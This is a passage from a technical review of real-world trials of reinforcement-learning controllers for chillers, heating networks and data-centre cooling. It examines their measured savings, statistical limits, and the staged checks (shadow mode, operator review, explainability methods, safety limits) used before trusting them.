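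A written rule could achieve much of the same gain. In the example, a target of 10°F above wet-bulb temperature gives 72°F on the mild day and 60°F at night, when total power would be about 191 kW if the chiller can run with water that cold. The California code guide describes a rule of this form. The trial therefore shows that BCOOLER beat tuned rules with a fixed condenser setpoint, but not how much of its advantage would have remained against rules that adjusted the setpoint to the weather.

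### A setpoint of 47°F under a limit of 45°F

The second strategy was to raise one chiller's setpoint to 47°F. The chiller controlled its water temperature using a sensor that read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so this brought the master reading exactly to its 45°F limit.

Whether this was right depends on which sensor was wrong, as these three possibilities show:

| Source of the 2°F difference | True temperature at a setpoint of 45°F | True temperature at a setpoint of 47°F |
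|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F high | 43°F | 45°F |
| Master sensor reads 2°F low | 45°F | 47°F |
| Each is wrong by 1°F | 44°F | 46°F |

In the first case, the plant had been overcooling its water, and an engineer who knew about the fault would have made the same change or recalibrated the sensor. In the second case, the old setpoint had been right. The specification had a gap because the owners cared about the water's temperature but had limited only one sensor's reading.

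BCOOLER would receive the same data in all three cases, so it would send the same command. It had learned how the master reading responds to the setpoint, but the facility configuration already specified which sensor to trust. Luo and colleagues therefore slightly overstate what BCOOLER learned when they describe it as learning to recalibrate the sensors internally.

The plant's own records could help an engineer decide. Luo and colleagues plotted a chiller's reading against the common pipe's for periods when only one chiller was running, since the two should then agree. One plant had three chillers. If only one of them disagreed with the master, that chiller's sensor would probably be wrong, but if all three read 2°F higher, the master would probably be wrong. Luo and colleagues mention that even perfectly calibrated sensors may differ, because they sit in slightly different places. With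 one chiller running, that is a poor explanation for this gap. Chilled water picks up heat on its way through a plant room, so the master, which is downstream, should read slightly higher than the chiller, and here it read lower. One of the plots does favour the first case. It shows a jump in the readings when somebody recalibrated the chiller sensors, so those sensors could drift a long way.

ASHE's guide for hospital engineers estimates a saving of 1.5 per cent per degree, so two degrees would save about 3 per cent, compared with a total saving of 9 or 13 per cent. If the master read low, that part of the saving came from supplying less cooling. If the chiller sensor read high, the saving was real, but a technician with a good thermometer could also have achieved it.

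A correction learned in this way can become wrong as soon as a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor. A setpoint of 47°F would then produce water that measures 47°F on both sensors, which is over the limit. BCOOLER retrained every day on all the data it had collected, so after 30 days of running, one day of new readings would make up about 3 per cent of its training set. Its networks could keep predicting 45°F for some time, and the plant would depend on the automatic return to the rule-based controller when a reading went too far over the limit.

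### The Darmstadt research factory

The second trial had the opposite result. The ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt has a high-temperature heating network with a gas boiler and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make both heat and electricity. It also has a heat store that the controller can charge and discharge, and a buffer tank between the heat producers and the consumers. The units' electricity is worth most when the grid price is high, so a good strategy would run them then, store the heat the factory does not need yet, and use it later.

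Lademann and colleagues describe the reward in words. In symbols it is

$$r_t = -C_t - w_1 D_t - w_2 N_t - w_3 V_t - w_4 X_t$$

where $C_t$ is the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance, less what the factory earns from its own electricity. $D_t$ is the deviation from the target temperature, $N_t$ the number of machines switched on, $V_t$ the breaches of the units' minimum running time, and $X_t$ is 1 if the training episode ends early. The costs are already in money, so only the other terms need weights, and each weight works as a price. The team set these prices by reference to the rule-based controller, on the reasoning that its behaviour reflects realistic priorities. The paper does not give the values, so nobody outside the team can run the paper checks that Knox and colleagues recommend.

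The RL controller made four decisions every three minutes. Each combined unit and the boiler could be off or run at one of two fixed setpoints, and the store could discharge, idle or charge, which gives $3^4 = 81$ possible commands. Software blocked any command that would stop a combined unit within three hours of starting it. The controller trained in a simulator on seven-day episodes, long enough to include a weekend. The team then ran the RL controller and the rule-based controller for 90 simulated days, and for three days each on the real network. They replayed the same heat demand, electricity demand and production schedule for both.

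| Measure | Better if | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | lower | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Security of supply: shortfall from target temperature (K) | lower | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | higher | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| System wear: running time (hours) | higher | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
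| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | lower | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | higher | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation the RL controller cut operating costs by 18 per cent and did better than the rule-based controller on everything except wear. On the wear measure, the combined units ran for an average of 4.4 hours, compared with 15.6 under the rules. This meets the manufacturer's minimum average of three hours, but it removes most of the margin that the rules left.

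On the real network, the RL controller's cost was 4 per cent higher than the rules' and its emissions were 1 per cent lower. It did worse at supplying heat, with the buffer tank falling 3.5°C short of its target, compared with 1.1°C under the rules. Lademann and colleagues attribute the RL controller's much lower total reward to this shortfall. Its total reward per day was −15 in simulation and −99 in reality, while the rules went from −20 to −32. The fallback did not prevent the shortfall and was not meant to. In production the target is 70°C and the rules take over only below 45°C, so the network can be much too cool for its users without triggering the fallback.

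### A heat store that never rested

Both in simulation and on the real network, the RL controller kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never ran the second combined unit. One benefit of keeping the store active is that its water adds to the network's thermal inertia, so temperatures change more slowly. For example, a surplus of 100 kW heats a 5 cubic metre tank by about 17 K in an hour, but by less than 6 K if another 10 cubic metres of stored water share the heat.

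However, the strategy does not exploit changes in the electricity price, for which Lademann and colleagues give three connected explanations:

- The controller had no forecasts. It knew the current electricity price but not the coming evening's. The factory could have supplied forecasts, and the designers left them out to imitate plants with fewer sensors and data.
- The reward weights, together with the delay between charging the store and benefiting from it, may have given too little support to long-term cost savings.
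- The discount factor made future rewards count for too little. The designers chose it by an automatic search along with other training settings, and judged the candidates by their undiscounted total.

The reward formula may also explain why the unit stayed idle. By leaving the unit off, a controller early in training can avoid the penalties for maintenance, starts and breaches of the minimum running time. To learn that the unit pays for itself, the controller has to run it for at least three hours at the right time of day, which is hard to discover by trial and error. The reward may also have penalized the constant switching of the store too little, because it measures wear by running time and doesn't cover the valves and pumps that reverse the flow in and out of the store.

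None of this explains the shortfall in heat. In simulation the same strategy kept the network closer to its target than the rules did, so the simulator must have been wrong about something that mattered to this strategy. The running times also suggest this, since the 4.4 hours in simulation became 10.8 on the real network. The team had calibrated the simulator on real data, and its electricity and gas totals over two days were within 6 and 5 per cent of the measured ones. Lademann, Clement and colleagues, in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, reported larger errors for an earlier model of the network, of 13.3 and 11.6 per cent over 24 hours. But several of the newer simulator's calibrated parameters had ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which indicates a remaining mismatch or faulty measurements. Energy totals can also agree while the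 temperature at a given moment is several degrees out, which matters for a strategy that keeps reversing the store.

The team made its comparison for the earlier model while the conventional controller was running the network. A simulator that passes such a test is accurate in the conditions that the controller's rules produce. An RL controller that behaves unusually creates other conditions, so the more unexpected its strategy, the less the test supports the simulator's predictions for it.

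Using a research factory helped the comparison because the team could control demand, and the weather has a negligible effect on this network. But the team could not control how much heat was in the tanks when each run began. If a 10 cubic metre store started one run 20 K warmer than the other, it would hold about 230 kWh of extra heat. For a factory that uses 100 kW on average, that is 3 per cent of its needs over three days, about the size of the measured difference in cost, but only 0.1 per cent over 90 days. The difference in cost could therefore be due to the starting conditions. A shortfall three times as large is harder to explain this way. Lademann and colleagues expect further technical, organisational and economic difficulties in a commercial factory. They also tested only one network, and others may behave differently.

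The same project also tested other advanced controllers. Its data, published as *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, include runs with model predictive control, which plans ahead using an explicit model, and with an auction in which software agents bid for heat.

### Slower fans in a data centre

Zhan and colleagues trained their RL controller without a simulator, on 15 to 20 months of logs from two server rooms that host a large video-sharing website. They compared it with the PID controllers that normally ran the rooms, one for each air-cooling unit. The data centre's operator let the RL controller run four units in each room at first, then six, and finally all of them.

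They measured the electricity used by the cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by the servers. The main comparison uses periods with similar server load.

| Period in 2024 | Controller | Room A (%) | Room B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May, 6.5 hours | PID | 4.42 | 6.03 |
| 6 May, 7.5 hours | PID | 4.32 | 6.04 |
| 7 to 9 May, 6.5 or 7.5 hours a day | RL on four or six units | 3.62 to 3.68 | 5.16 to 5.19 |
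| 23 to 29 September | RL on all units | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| 11 to 12 November (A), 30 October to 1 November (B) | RL on all units | 3.40 | 4.85 |

Zhan and colleagues calculate savings of 14 to 21 per cent from these numbers. The May savings, 14 to 18 per cent, come from comparing neighbouring days. The 21 per cent matches a comparison between November and the PID result for 6 May, half a year earlier. Two facts make this gap less worrying. The typical power figures they give for the rooms imply ratios of about 4.5 and 6.1 per cent, so the PID days in May were ordinary. They also recorded the autumn days when the RL controller took over all the units, and the ratio fell clearly in both rooms while the server load was steady.

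The RL controller learned to slow the fans and open the chilled water valves slightly wider, so that less air passed over colder coils. It kept adjusting the fan speeds, whereas the PID controllers had often held them nearly constant for long periods. If fans account for nearly all the units' electricity, a saving of 16 per cent requires slowing them by only 6 per cent, because fan power varies with the cube of speed ($0.94^3 \approx 0.83$).

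The air in the cold aisles became slightly cooler even though the RL controller used less power. In the hot aisles behind the servers, temperatures clustered around 29°C and 31.5°C under PID control and stayed close to 30°C under the RL controller. Zhan and colleagues plausibly suggest that the PID controllers wasted power by repeatedly overshooting and correcting, and that coordinating the units removed this waste.

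The reward's weights may also explain why the cold aisles did not warm up. Each weight was the reciprocal of its term's average in the logs, so every term averaged 1 under the old controller. Suppose that a cold aisle sensor had always read 3°C below its limit, and that temperatures enter the formula in degrees. The unweighted penalty is then only 0.049, so the weight is about 20. Letting the aisle warm by one degree would raise the weighted penalty from 1 to 2.6, while slowing every fan by 10 per cent would reduce the fan term only from 1 to 0.73, which is far too little to compensate. A cautious old controller therefore leads to a large weight on temperature, which makes the new controller cautious too, even though nobody chose that weight directly.

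In a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, multiplying the weight on cold aisle temperature by 5 and then by 10 changed the energy ratio from 29.7 per cent to 29.4 and then 31.0 under low load, and from 26.9 to 27.5 and then 26.1 under high load. No pattern is visible, and the spread of about 5 per cent between six-hour runs is much smaller than the savings in the data centre. In the same room, two other RL methods used less energy but did badly at keeping the cold aisle under its temperature limit.

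### How much energy 14 to 21 per cent was

The saving that Zhan and colleagues report covers only the cooling units inside the server rooms, not the chillers, pumps and cooling towers, although they describe it as a saving in the data centre's cooling system. In May it was about 4 kW in a room whose servers draw 550 kW, and 5 to 6 kW in one whose servers draw about 600 kW, or roughly 1 per cent of the servers' power. They say cooling takes 30 to 40 per cent of a typical data centre's energy. If cooling takes 30 per cent and servers 60, a saving of 1 per cent of the servers' power is 2 per cent of the power used for cooling.

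Opening the valves wider could also have moved some of the energy use upstream, to the pumps and chillers. Zhan and colleagues found that neither the speed of the chilled water pumps nor the temperature of the arriving water changed noticeably when the RL controller took over. This check is weak if the same pumps serve the rest of a large building, since a few extra kilowatts would not be noticeable. The heat balance is stronger evidence. The chillers remove the heat of both the servers and the fans, and slower fans produce less heat, so the load on the chillers should fall slightly.

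The saving did not always grow with the number of units under RL control. On 7 May the RL controller ran four of the 11 units in room A, and the room's total power use fell by 18 per cent. If all the units had drawn equal power before and the other seven did not change, those four must have cut theirs by about half. That is possible, since a fan at 80 per cent of its speed uses about half the power. But with all 11 units under RL control in September, the saving was 16 per cent. The first four units may have had the most room to save power, or the remaining PID controllers may have responded by slowing their own fans. In separate three-hour tests, the saving did grow with the number of units.

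Global Data Solutions, which funded the research, employs several of the co-authors, and Zhan and colleagues are now recruiting for a start-up in the same field. An independent replication would be stronger evidence than another trial by the same team.

### What a short trial can detect

Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik (2026), in *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control*, write that most studies of RL in energy management rely on simulations or short-term trials. How short is too short depends on the size of the effect. If a plant's daily energy use varies by a fraction $s$ for reasons that the researchers have not matched, and each controller runs for $n$ days, the measured difference has a standard error of

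$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

A difference less than twice this size could easily be due to chance. With an illustrative $s$ of 10 per cent, the three designs compare as follows.

| Days per controller | Where | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One day against another | 14% |
| 3 | Darmstadt | 8% |
| 14 | The longer runs in the data centre | 4% |
| About 45 | BCOOLER | 2% |

BCOOLER's savings of 9 and 13 per cent are well above this error. Darmstadt's 4 per cent difference in cost is not, although the controlled demand there probably kept $s$ below 10 per cent. In the data centre, where the weather hardly affects the server rooms, the two PID days in May differed by 2 per cent in one room and almost nothing in the other, so even single days were informative.

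The formula assumes that days differ at random, which fails if conditions drift. Zhan and colleagues' longest comparison ran the RL controller on four units from 17 June to 1 July and then PID control from 2 to 16 July. If the energy needed for cooling changed steadily by 0.3 per cent a day, two 14-day blocks would produce a false difference of about 4 per cent, while alternating the controllers daily would produce at most 0.3 per cent. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), each controller ran the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. The same drift would produce a false difference of 9 per cent there, before any correction for the weather.

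Short trials give the weakest evidence about rare events. Zhan and colleagues saw no thermal violation in more than 2,000 hours. When something has not happened in $n$ independent observations, $3/n$ is a rough upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, on how often it happens. For 2,000 hours the limit is 0.15 per cent, so their record rules out frequent overheating but is consistent with about 13 hours of it a year. Successive hours are not independent, so the true limit is higher. A chiller failure in a heatwave may not occur during any trial that an owner would pay for.

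Alternating controllers for three months also cannot show how a strategy affects the machines over time. BCOOLER runs the condenser water colder, which makes the tower fans work harder and could eventually wear them out or leave more scale as water evaporates. Because the controllers alternate daily, a worn fan or a fouled chiller would make both less efficient, and the comparison would not show which controller caused the damage. Running one controller for a whole year and the other for the next would reveal such effects, but weather and load would be much less closely matched. Luo and colleagues say that chillers foul over months to years, so most of the fouling would have appeared after their trials ended.

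## How strategies were checked before they were trusted

Before a trial like BCOOLER's can begin, someone must decide that the controller is fit to run the plant. The teams at the Trane plants, Yokkaichi and Google made that decision in stages and kept limits and fallbacks in place afterwards.

Colder condenser water is a good test case for these checks because whether it saves power depends on the weather. In the previous section's invented plant, lowering the water from 80°F to 68°F saves 39 kW on a cool night and wastes 14 kW on a mild day. Ideally, the checks would allow the change on the cool night and block it on the mild day.

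### Testing the model behind the commands

BCOOLER chose its commands by comparing predictions, so a bad prediction could lead to a bad command. Luo and colleagues started with less than a year of data from the conventional rules, which had rarely varied their settings. Networks trained on this data predicted energy use well from the weather and the load, but their predictions often did not change at all when the team changed only the command.

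The same thing would happen in the invented plant if the rules had always held the condenser water at 80°F. A network could learn to correctly predict that the plant draws 244 kW on mild days and 241 kW on cool nights. It would also predict 241 kW for a cool night with the water at 68°F, so the controller would have no reason to try colder water. The network's average error on recorded data, the usual measure of its accuracy, cannot reveal this fault if the records contain no night with the water at 68°F.

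The team tested how the predictions responded to commands. Engineers first worked out how the plant ought to respond, using their knowledge of cooling systems and the historical data. For example, they knew that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy, and they found out how much from the low-load records. They eventually had a few dozen such relationships. In each test, they took a recorded situation, changed one command and compared the predicted effect with the expected one. In one test, they moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree either side of 42°F.

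When there were too many tests to inspect one by one, the team combined them into a single score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\;\frac{1}{D_r}\sum_{d=1}^{D_r}\frac{\big|\,\Delta^{\text{predicted}}_{d,r}-\Delta^{\text{expected}}_{d,r}\big|}{n_r}$$

Here $R$ is the number of relationships, $D_r$ is the number of situations in which the team tested relationship $r$, $\Delta$ is the effect of changing the command, and $n_r$ puts different quantities on a common scale. Lower is better. With two invented tests and $n_r$ set to 20 kW, the score separates a network that ignores the commands from one that has roughly learned their effects:

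| Change of command | Expected effect (kW) | Network that ignores commands (kW) | Network that responds (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chillers to one, at low load | −42 | 0 | −35 |
| Condenser water from 80°F to 76°F, cool night | −14 | 0 | −10 |
| Score | | 1.40 | 0.28 |

The combined score became the main criterion for releasing a new model. To improve it, the team cut the networks' inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50 and used different inputs for different groups of predictions. These changes sometimes increased the average error, but the team accepted this because the controller had to predict the effects of its commands. The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use until the team trained them only on BCOOLER's own data.

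A test based on engineers' expectations can penalise an accurate network. Suppose the engineers believed the change from 80°F to 76°F saved only 4 kW, when it really saved 14 kW. An accurate network would score 0.5 on that test, while one that shared their mistake would score 0. Averaging over 30 tests reduces this problem, since one such test adds less than 0.02 to the combined score. But it also weakens the check, because a network that gets one relationship backwards and the other 29 right still scores well.

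A strategy can be surprising even if every relationship behind it is familiar. Engineers already knew that colder condenser water helps the chiller and that faster fans use more power, but they had not worked out the best balance between the two for each hour's weather. The tests did not prescribe a balance either, so they could reject a network with strange physics without rejecting an unusual strategy.

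The tests had limitations. The rules kept the condenser water setpoint fixed, so their logs could not show the effect of changing it. The expected effect had to come from physics or from BCOOLER's own exploration. The tests also changed one command at a time, whereas BCOOLER set 12 at once, so they could miss a network that predicted the separate effects of colder water and fewer pumps correctly but got their combined effect wrong.

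### Simulators and engineering review

At Yokkaichi, the controller learned in a simulator that the team built from plant data. Engineers then reviewed its control actions, safety and likely energy savings. According to Control Global, the team went back to training if the behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.

The engineers' review is good at catching strategies that depend on an error in the simulator. If a simulated column separates butadiene with less heat than physics requires, an engineer will find no physical explanation for the saving. The review also catches pointless valve movements. But it can discard a good strategy that nobody understands yet, and the companies have not published which strategies they sent back. Even after the review, operators saw valve movements they had not thought of, which perhaps the engineers could explain but the operators on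 shift could not.

Experts can review an unexpected strategy more easily when power use is broken down by machine. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, trained several RL controllers on a digital twin of a data centre, a simulator kept matched to the real plant's readings. Their design simulates each command on the twin before sending it, moves unsafe commands to the nearest safe value, and lets an expert approve or change the result. One controller consistently chose colder chilled water than the rule-based control did. The breakdown showed that the chillers used more power, but the pumps and fans used less because the plant needed to move less water and air.

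The same breakdown would explain colder condenser water in the invented plant. On the cool night, lowering the water from 80°F to 68°F cuts chiller power by 42 kW and raises fan power by 3 kW. On the mild day, the same change also cuts chiller power by 42 kW but raises fan power by 56 kW. An engineer can compare each number with the manufacturer's data without understanding neural networks.

Zhang and colleagues' results all come from the twin, which predicted the cooling plant's total power with an average error of 1.86 per cent. The best controller saved 4.09 per cent. That saving may be real, because some of the twin's error cancels out when both controllers run on it. However, the error was measured on the plant's historical operation, while the saving depends on how the plant would behave with colder water than the rules supply.

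A simulator made from operating logs can have the same fault as BCOOLER's early networks. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the chilled water valves of hotel air-conditioning units. The team's first simulator predicted what would happen next by looking up the seven most similar moments in the logs. In the logs, valves are open when rooms are hot, because the old controller opens them to cool the rooms. For some units, the simulator reproduced this link without the cooling effect. On 26 of 45 units, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions in the simulator, although they rose and fell together in the real data. The team found the fault by testing the simulator's response to the valve, corrected it unit by unit, and later gave up the simulator.

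A simulator can give misleading results even without this fault. The Darmstadt team had calibrated its simulator on real data, but the controller that did well in simulation left the real heating network too cool.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new controller receives live readings and computes commands, but the software only records those commands while the old controller continues to run the plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes four stages: training in a simulator, a test on a small physical rig, shadow mode, and limited control of non-critical equipment. The last three are still plans.

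CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, chose shadow mode for a controller at one of its chilled water plants. The controller plans ahead with a model made partly of neural networks and does not use RL. *Energy-Optimal Predictive Controller for Chiller-Based Cooling Plants of Accelerator Facilities*, by Monteiro, Bunijevac and colleagues, describes a plan to spend a couple of months in shadow mode collecting feedback, adjusting the controller and training the operators. The operators' screen shows the requested value of each setpoint next to the value in use. The old rules stay in the plant's control hardware as a backup in case the new controller or its connection fails.

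Ali and colleagues have the more detailed results. Since 19 September 2026, their controller has run in shadow mode on 104 units at a hotel, and the first observations showed several mismatches between its training and the real building:

- On one class of unit that it had never trained on, the controller swung the valve between extremes.
- Fans were off in 23 per cent of the readings from the small room units, although the training logs had shown them as always on.
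- The energy readings were unusable until somebody repaired a meter.

Any of these could have caused trouble if the commands had reached the valves. Finding them is the main benefit of shadow mode, because a simulator built from the logs would contain the same mistakes as the logs.

Shadow mode cannot show what the commands would have done. In the invented plant, the record of a cool night would show a request for 68°F beside an actual setpoint of 80°F. An engineer could confirm that the request was within limits and rose as the morning warmed up, but could not tell whether the tower would have reached 68°F, how much power the fans would have drawn or whether the chiller would have run properly. Ali and colleagues conclude that shadow running and replays of old data can show that a controller is fit to take over, but only a live trial can show that it does better. They estimate that such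 a trial would need about four weeks to measure a 10 per cent saving to within half its size, and about four months for a 5 per cent saving, both at a confidence level of only 68 per cent.

A second limitation of shadow mode is that the plant stays in the conditions that the old controller produces. At the hotel, safety software lets each command move a valve by at most 10 percentage points from its last actual position. In shadow mode the old controller sets that position, so the new controller's recorded command is never far from it. Once in charge, the new controller could take a valve from fully closed to fully open in 50 minutes, one step every five minutes. The software rarely had to apply this limit in the first observations, but the record still gives little evidence of where a long run of the new controller's own decisions would lead.

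One of Ali and colleagues' measures checks unexpected strategies by taking every command that differs from the old controller's by at least 5 percentage points and counting how many differ in the physically right direction. Opening a chilled water valve further in a room that is too hot would presumably count as right. This works for a valve with one obvious effect, but the right direction for condenser water depends on the weather and the load. An engineer would need a model of the plant to do the counting, and errors in the model could make the count wrong.

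The hotel software can promote a unit out of shadow mode after five hours if the predicted rate of violations is below 40 per cent, and it demotes the unit if the measured rate reaches 60 per cent. Operators can also promote a unit themselves, but commands reach a valve only if a separate register lists the unit as live. The thresholds are loose, and five hours is too short to include both a hot afternoon and a cool night.

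### People carrying out the commands

In a human-in-the-loop phase, the controller's commands affect the plant, but a person can refuse them. Operators at Yokkaichi spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations and entering the settings they accepted. If it made recommendations about every 15 minutes, as often as the operators had been adjusting the valves, they judged about 17,000. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told the Yokogawa conference that this long period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

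Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) describes a trial at the drug company's largest manufacturing site, in West Point, Pennsylvania. This is a vendor's account, since Phaidra sells RL control for cooling plants. For a month in spring 2021, Phaidra's controller recommended setpoints for one of the site's four chiller plants, and staff reviewed them and entered the ones they agreed with. Staff also gave Phaidra feedback on any change they did not make, which it used to improve the controller.

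When operators explain why they refuse a recommendation, engineers can learn of a constraint that nobody had written down. For example, the controller might recommend condenser water at 58°F on a cold night, and an operator might refuse because an old chiller shuts itself down when the water is below 65°F. The engineers can then add 65°F as a lower limit for that chiller. If the operator gave no reason, the controller might learn to avoid cold water on all the chillers, including newer ones that can use it.

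Manual entry also changes the strategy being tested. A controller may want a new setpoint every five minutes, but a person might enter one every few hours. If somebody enters 68°F in the invented plant at night and does not change it until the afternoon, the plant draws 258 kW on a mild day when it could have drawn 233 kW, so a good strategy would look 11 per cent worse than it is. A controller can also look better than it is if staff refuse its bad recommendations, since the measured saving then comes from both the controller and the staff.

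Phaidra reports that the Merck trial used 16.2 per cent less energy than the conventional rules, improved temperature stability by 70.5 per cent and cut unnecessary running of equipment by 50.9 per cent. Merck then approved autonomous control of all four plants, and by the end of 2022 the controllers were running each plant 84 per cent of the time on average. Operators could return a plant to local control whenever they needed to work on the equipment.

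The results after this change were less impressive than in the trial. Phaidra and Merck concluded that the problem was the water loop shared by the four plants, and in early 2023 they added a fifth controller to divide the load among the plants. A trial at one plant could not have revealed this problem. A single controller may improve its own plant's figures by leaving some of the load to the other plants, but four controllers cannot all do that at once. The season may also have contributed, since the trial covered only a month in spring and BCOOLER's savings were largest in cool weather.

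### Explaining the commands

People who approve a command want to know the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues cite Uptime Institute surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions in data centres fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024. They link the fall partly to the lack of transparency in those decisions.

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, tried three methods on a controller for the air compressors of a tool factory. It had trained in simulation, and on one day of real factory data it used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller. The methods were:

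- *Input perturbation*: the team fed the controller invented situations, with the air pressure fixed and the forecast demand rising from zero to three times the maximum output of the largest compressor, and looked at the commands. When pressure was low, output rose with demand, and further compressors started in steps.
- *Sensitivity analysis*: they calculated how much a tiny change in each input would change the command.
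- *SHAP*: this method, from game theory, divides the difference between one command and the average command among the inputs.

Suppose the average condenser water setpoint is 74°F and the controller sets it to 68°F. SHAP might attribute −5 degrees to the low wet-bulb temperature, −2 to the load and +1 to everything else. This would reassure an operator that the controller was responding to the weather. It would not show whether 68°F saves energy, because SHAP explains how the inputs led to the command and leaves out the command's effect on the plant. SHAP would also have been little help with the 47°F setpoint at the Trane plant. It might have pointed to the master sensor's reading, but it could not have shown whether that sensor was accurate.

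In Bezold and colleagues' SHAP analysis, the pressure and the next forecast demand generally influenced the controller most, as an engineer would expect. After only five rounds of training, the most influential input was the current level of one compressor, so an odd ranking may be a sign of too little training. The analysis added up the commands to all the compressors, so it could not explain how the controller divided the work among them. A plausible explanation also does not show that the objective is right. The published reward, for example, penalises pressure above a reference value but has no term for pressure that is too low. Taken literally, it would favour switching the compressors off, so something else in the training must have prevented this.

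Operators often ask questions such as why the controller did not do what they would have done. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to answer such questions. One model chooses the analysis a question needs, others write and check any code, and another explains the result in words. A user can ask what would have happened under a more cautious strategy or a simple on-off rule. The software chose the right analysis 96.7 per cent of the time.

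For the invented plant, an answer would compare 241 kW at 80°F with 202 kW at 68°F, which is far more useful to an operator than a list of influential inputs. But these numbers have to come from a simulator, so the explanation repeats any of the simulator's errors, and its fluent English makes them harder to doubt. Kim and colleagues tested their software only on a simulated system of four water tanks. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, lists an explanation tool for building energy management as tested in simulation but not validated in a working building.

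Another approach is to make the strategy readable from the start. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) uses RL to adjust the numbers in a chemical plant's existing operating recipe and in the simple controllers under it. For condenser water, the recipe might be to hold the water a certain number of degrees above wet-bulb temperature but never below a certain minimum, and RL would choose the two numbers. Anyone could read the resulting rule and object to it. However, RL can only find strategies that the recipe can express, so it could not learn to move two valves together if the recipe treats them separately.

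Explaining individual commands may not be enough. Lademann and colleagues point out that even a controller that performs well may operate very differently from the familiar rules, which can make operators less willing to accept it. In Darmstadt, someone might have found a reasonable explanation for each decision to charge or discharge the heat store and still wondered why the store was never idle.

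### Limits on a running plant

Google's engineers assumed that some bad commands would get past every earlier check. Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms for the system that sends commands directly to the cooling equipment:

| Mechanism | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Estimating uncertainty and dropping low-confidence commands | Situations unlike the training data |
| Checking each command twice, in the cloud and on site | Commands that break a known limit |
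| Monitoring the limits continuously | Limits broken despite the checks |
| Switching automatically to a neutral state | A broken limit that nobody has dealt with |
| Changing over smoothly | Sudden jumps when control changes hands |
| Keeping the cloud and the site in constant contact | Lost connections |
| Keeping rules as a backup | Having nothing to run the plant without AI |
| Letting people override the system | Anything an operator notices |

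The double check uses two lists of limits. The data centre's operators define the list that the cloud software uses, and the local control system has its own. If each list misses one bad command in a hundred, and their misses are independent, only one in ten thousand gets through both. If somebody copied one list from the other, one in a hundred still gets through. A faulty sensor that both checks rely on would make both fail.

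Dropping uncertain commands delays unfamiliar strategies but doesn't necessarily block them permanently. BCOOLER, for example, adds the uncertainty to the predicted power when comparing commands. On the cool night in the invented plant, the networks might predict 214 ± 3 kW at 72°F and 202 ± 18 kW at 68°F. The adjusted figures are 217 and 220 kW, so the controller stays at 72°F. If occasional exploration later reduces the uncertainty at 68°F to 5 kW, the adjusted figure there falls to 207 kW and the controller switches to 68°F.

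A narrow operating range is cruder, but it is the best protection against harm that nobody foresaw. If engineers applied Google's approach to the invented plant, they might forbid condenser water below 72°F. This would give up 12 of the 39 kW that the controller could save on a cool night, but it would prevent every problem that occurs only in colder water, including those missing from both lists of limits. Gamble and Gao planned to widen Google's range as the technology matured. By comparison, BCOOLER's basic range for the cooling tower temperature at one Trane plant was 40 to 100°F, although other constraints may have narrowed it in practice.

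At the Trane plants, conventional rules controlled the equipment by default. The building management system accepted BCOOLER's recommendations only after its operator turned on a switch. The system also ran its own safety checks and could modify a command before passing it to the equipment. Modifying commands this way is sensible, but it can spoil the training data if the records contain the command the controller sent instead of the one the plant carried out. Ali and colleagues' software avoids the problem by recording the valve position that was in force.

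After somebody at either company switched BCOOLER off by hand, Trane had to turn the switch back on before BCOOLER could resume. The automatic fallback to the rules also helped engineers find faults. They discovered some bad sensor data only when they investigated why control had returned to the rules.

After a plant changes over to the rules, it takes time to return to the conditions they normally produce. In the invented plant, the rules would take over with the water at 68°F and a target of 80°F. If the target jumped to 80°F at once, the tower fans would slow abruptly and the chiller would soon have to work harder. A smooth changeover like Google's is meant to make the change gradual. Here, raising the target by 2°F every five minutes would spread it over half an hour.

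ENEOS Materials put rule-based limits around its controller and left the column's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems active. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". These protections don't depend on anyone understanding the strategy, so they work equally well against familiar and unfamiliar mistakes.

A safe strategy can still be wasteful. If the controller chose 68°F on a mild day in the invented plant, it would waste 14 kW, or 6 per cent, without breaking any limit. None of Google's eight mechanisms is designed to catch this, though an operator might notice the fans. The best remedy is to keep comparing the controller with the rules after release, as Luo and colleagues did regularly with BCOOLER.

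### Controllers that keep learning

A controller that keeps training can develop a new strategy after it has passed every check. BCOOLER retrained every day, so a single test before release would soon have been out of date.

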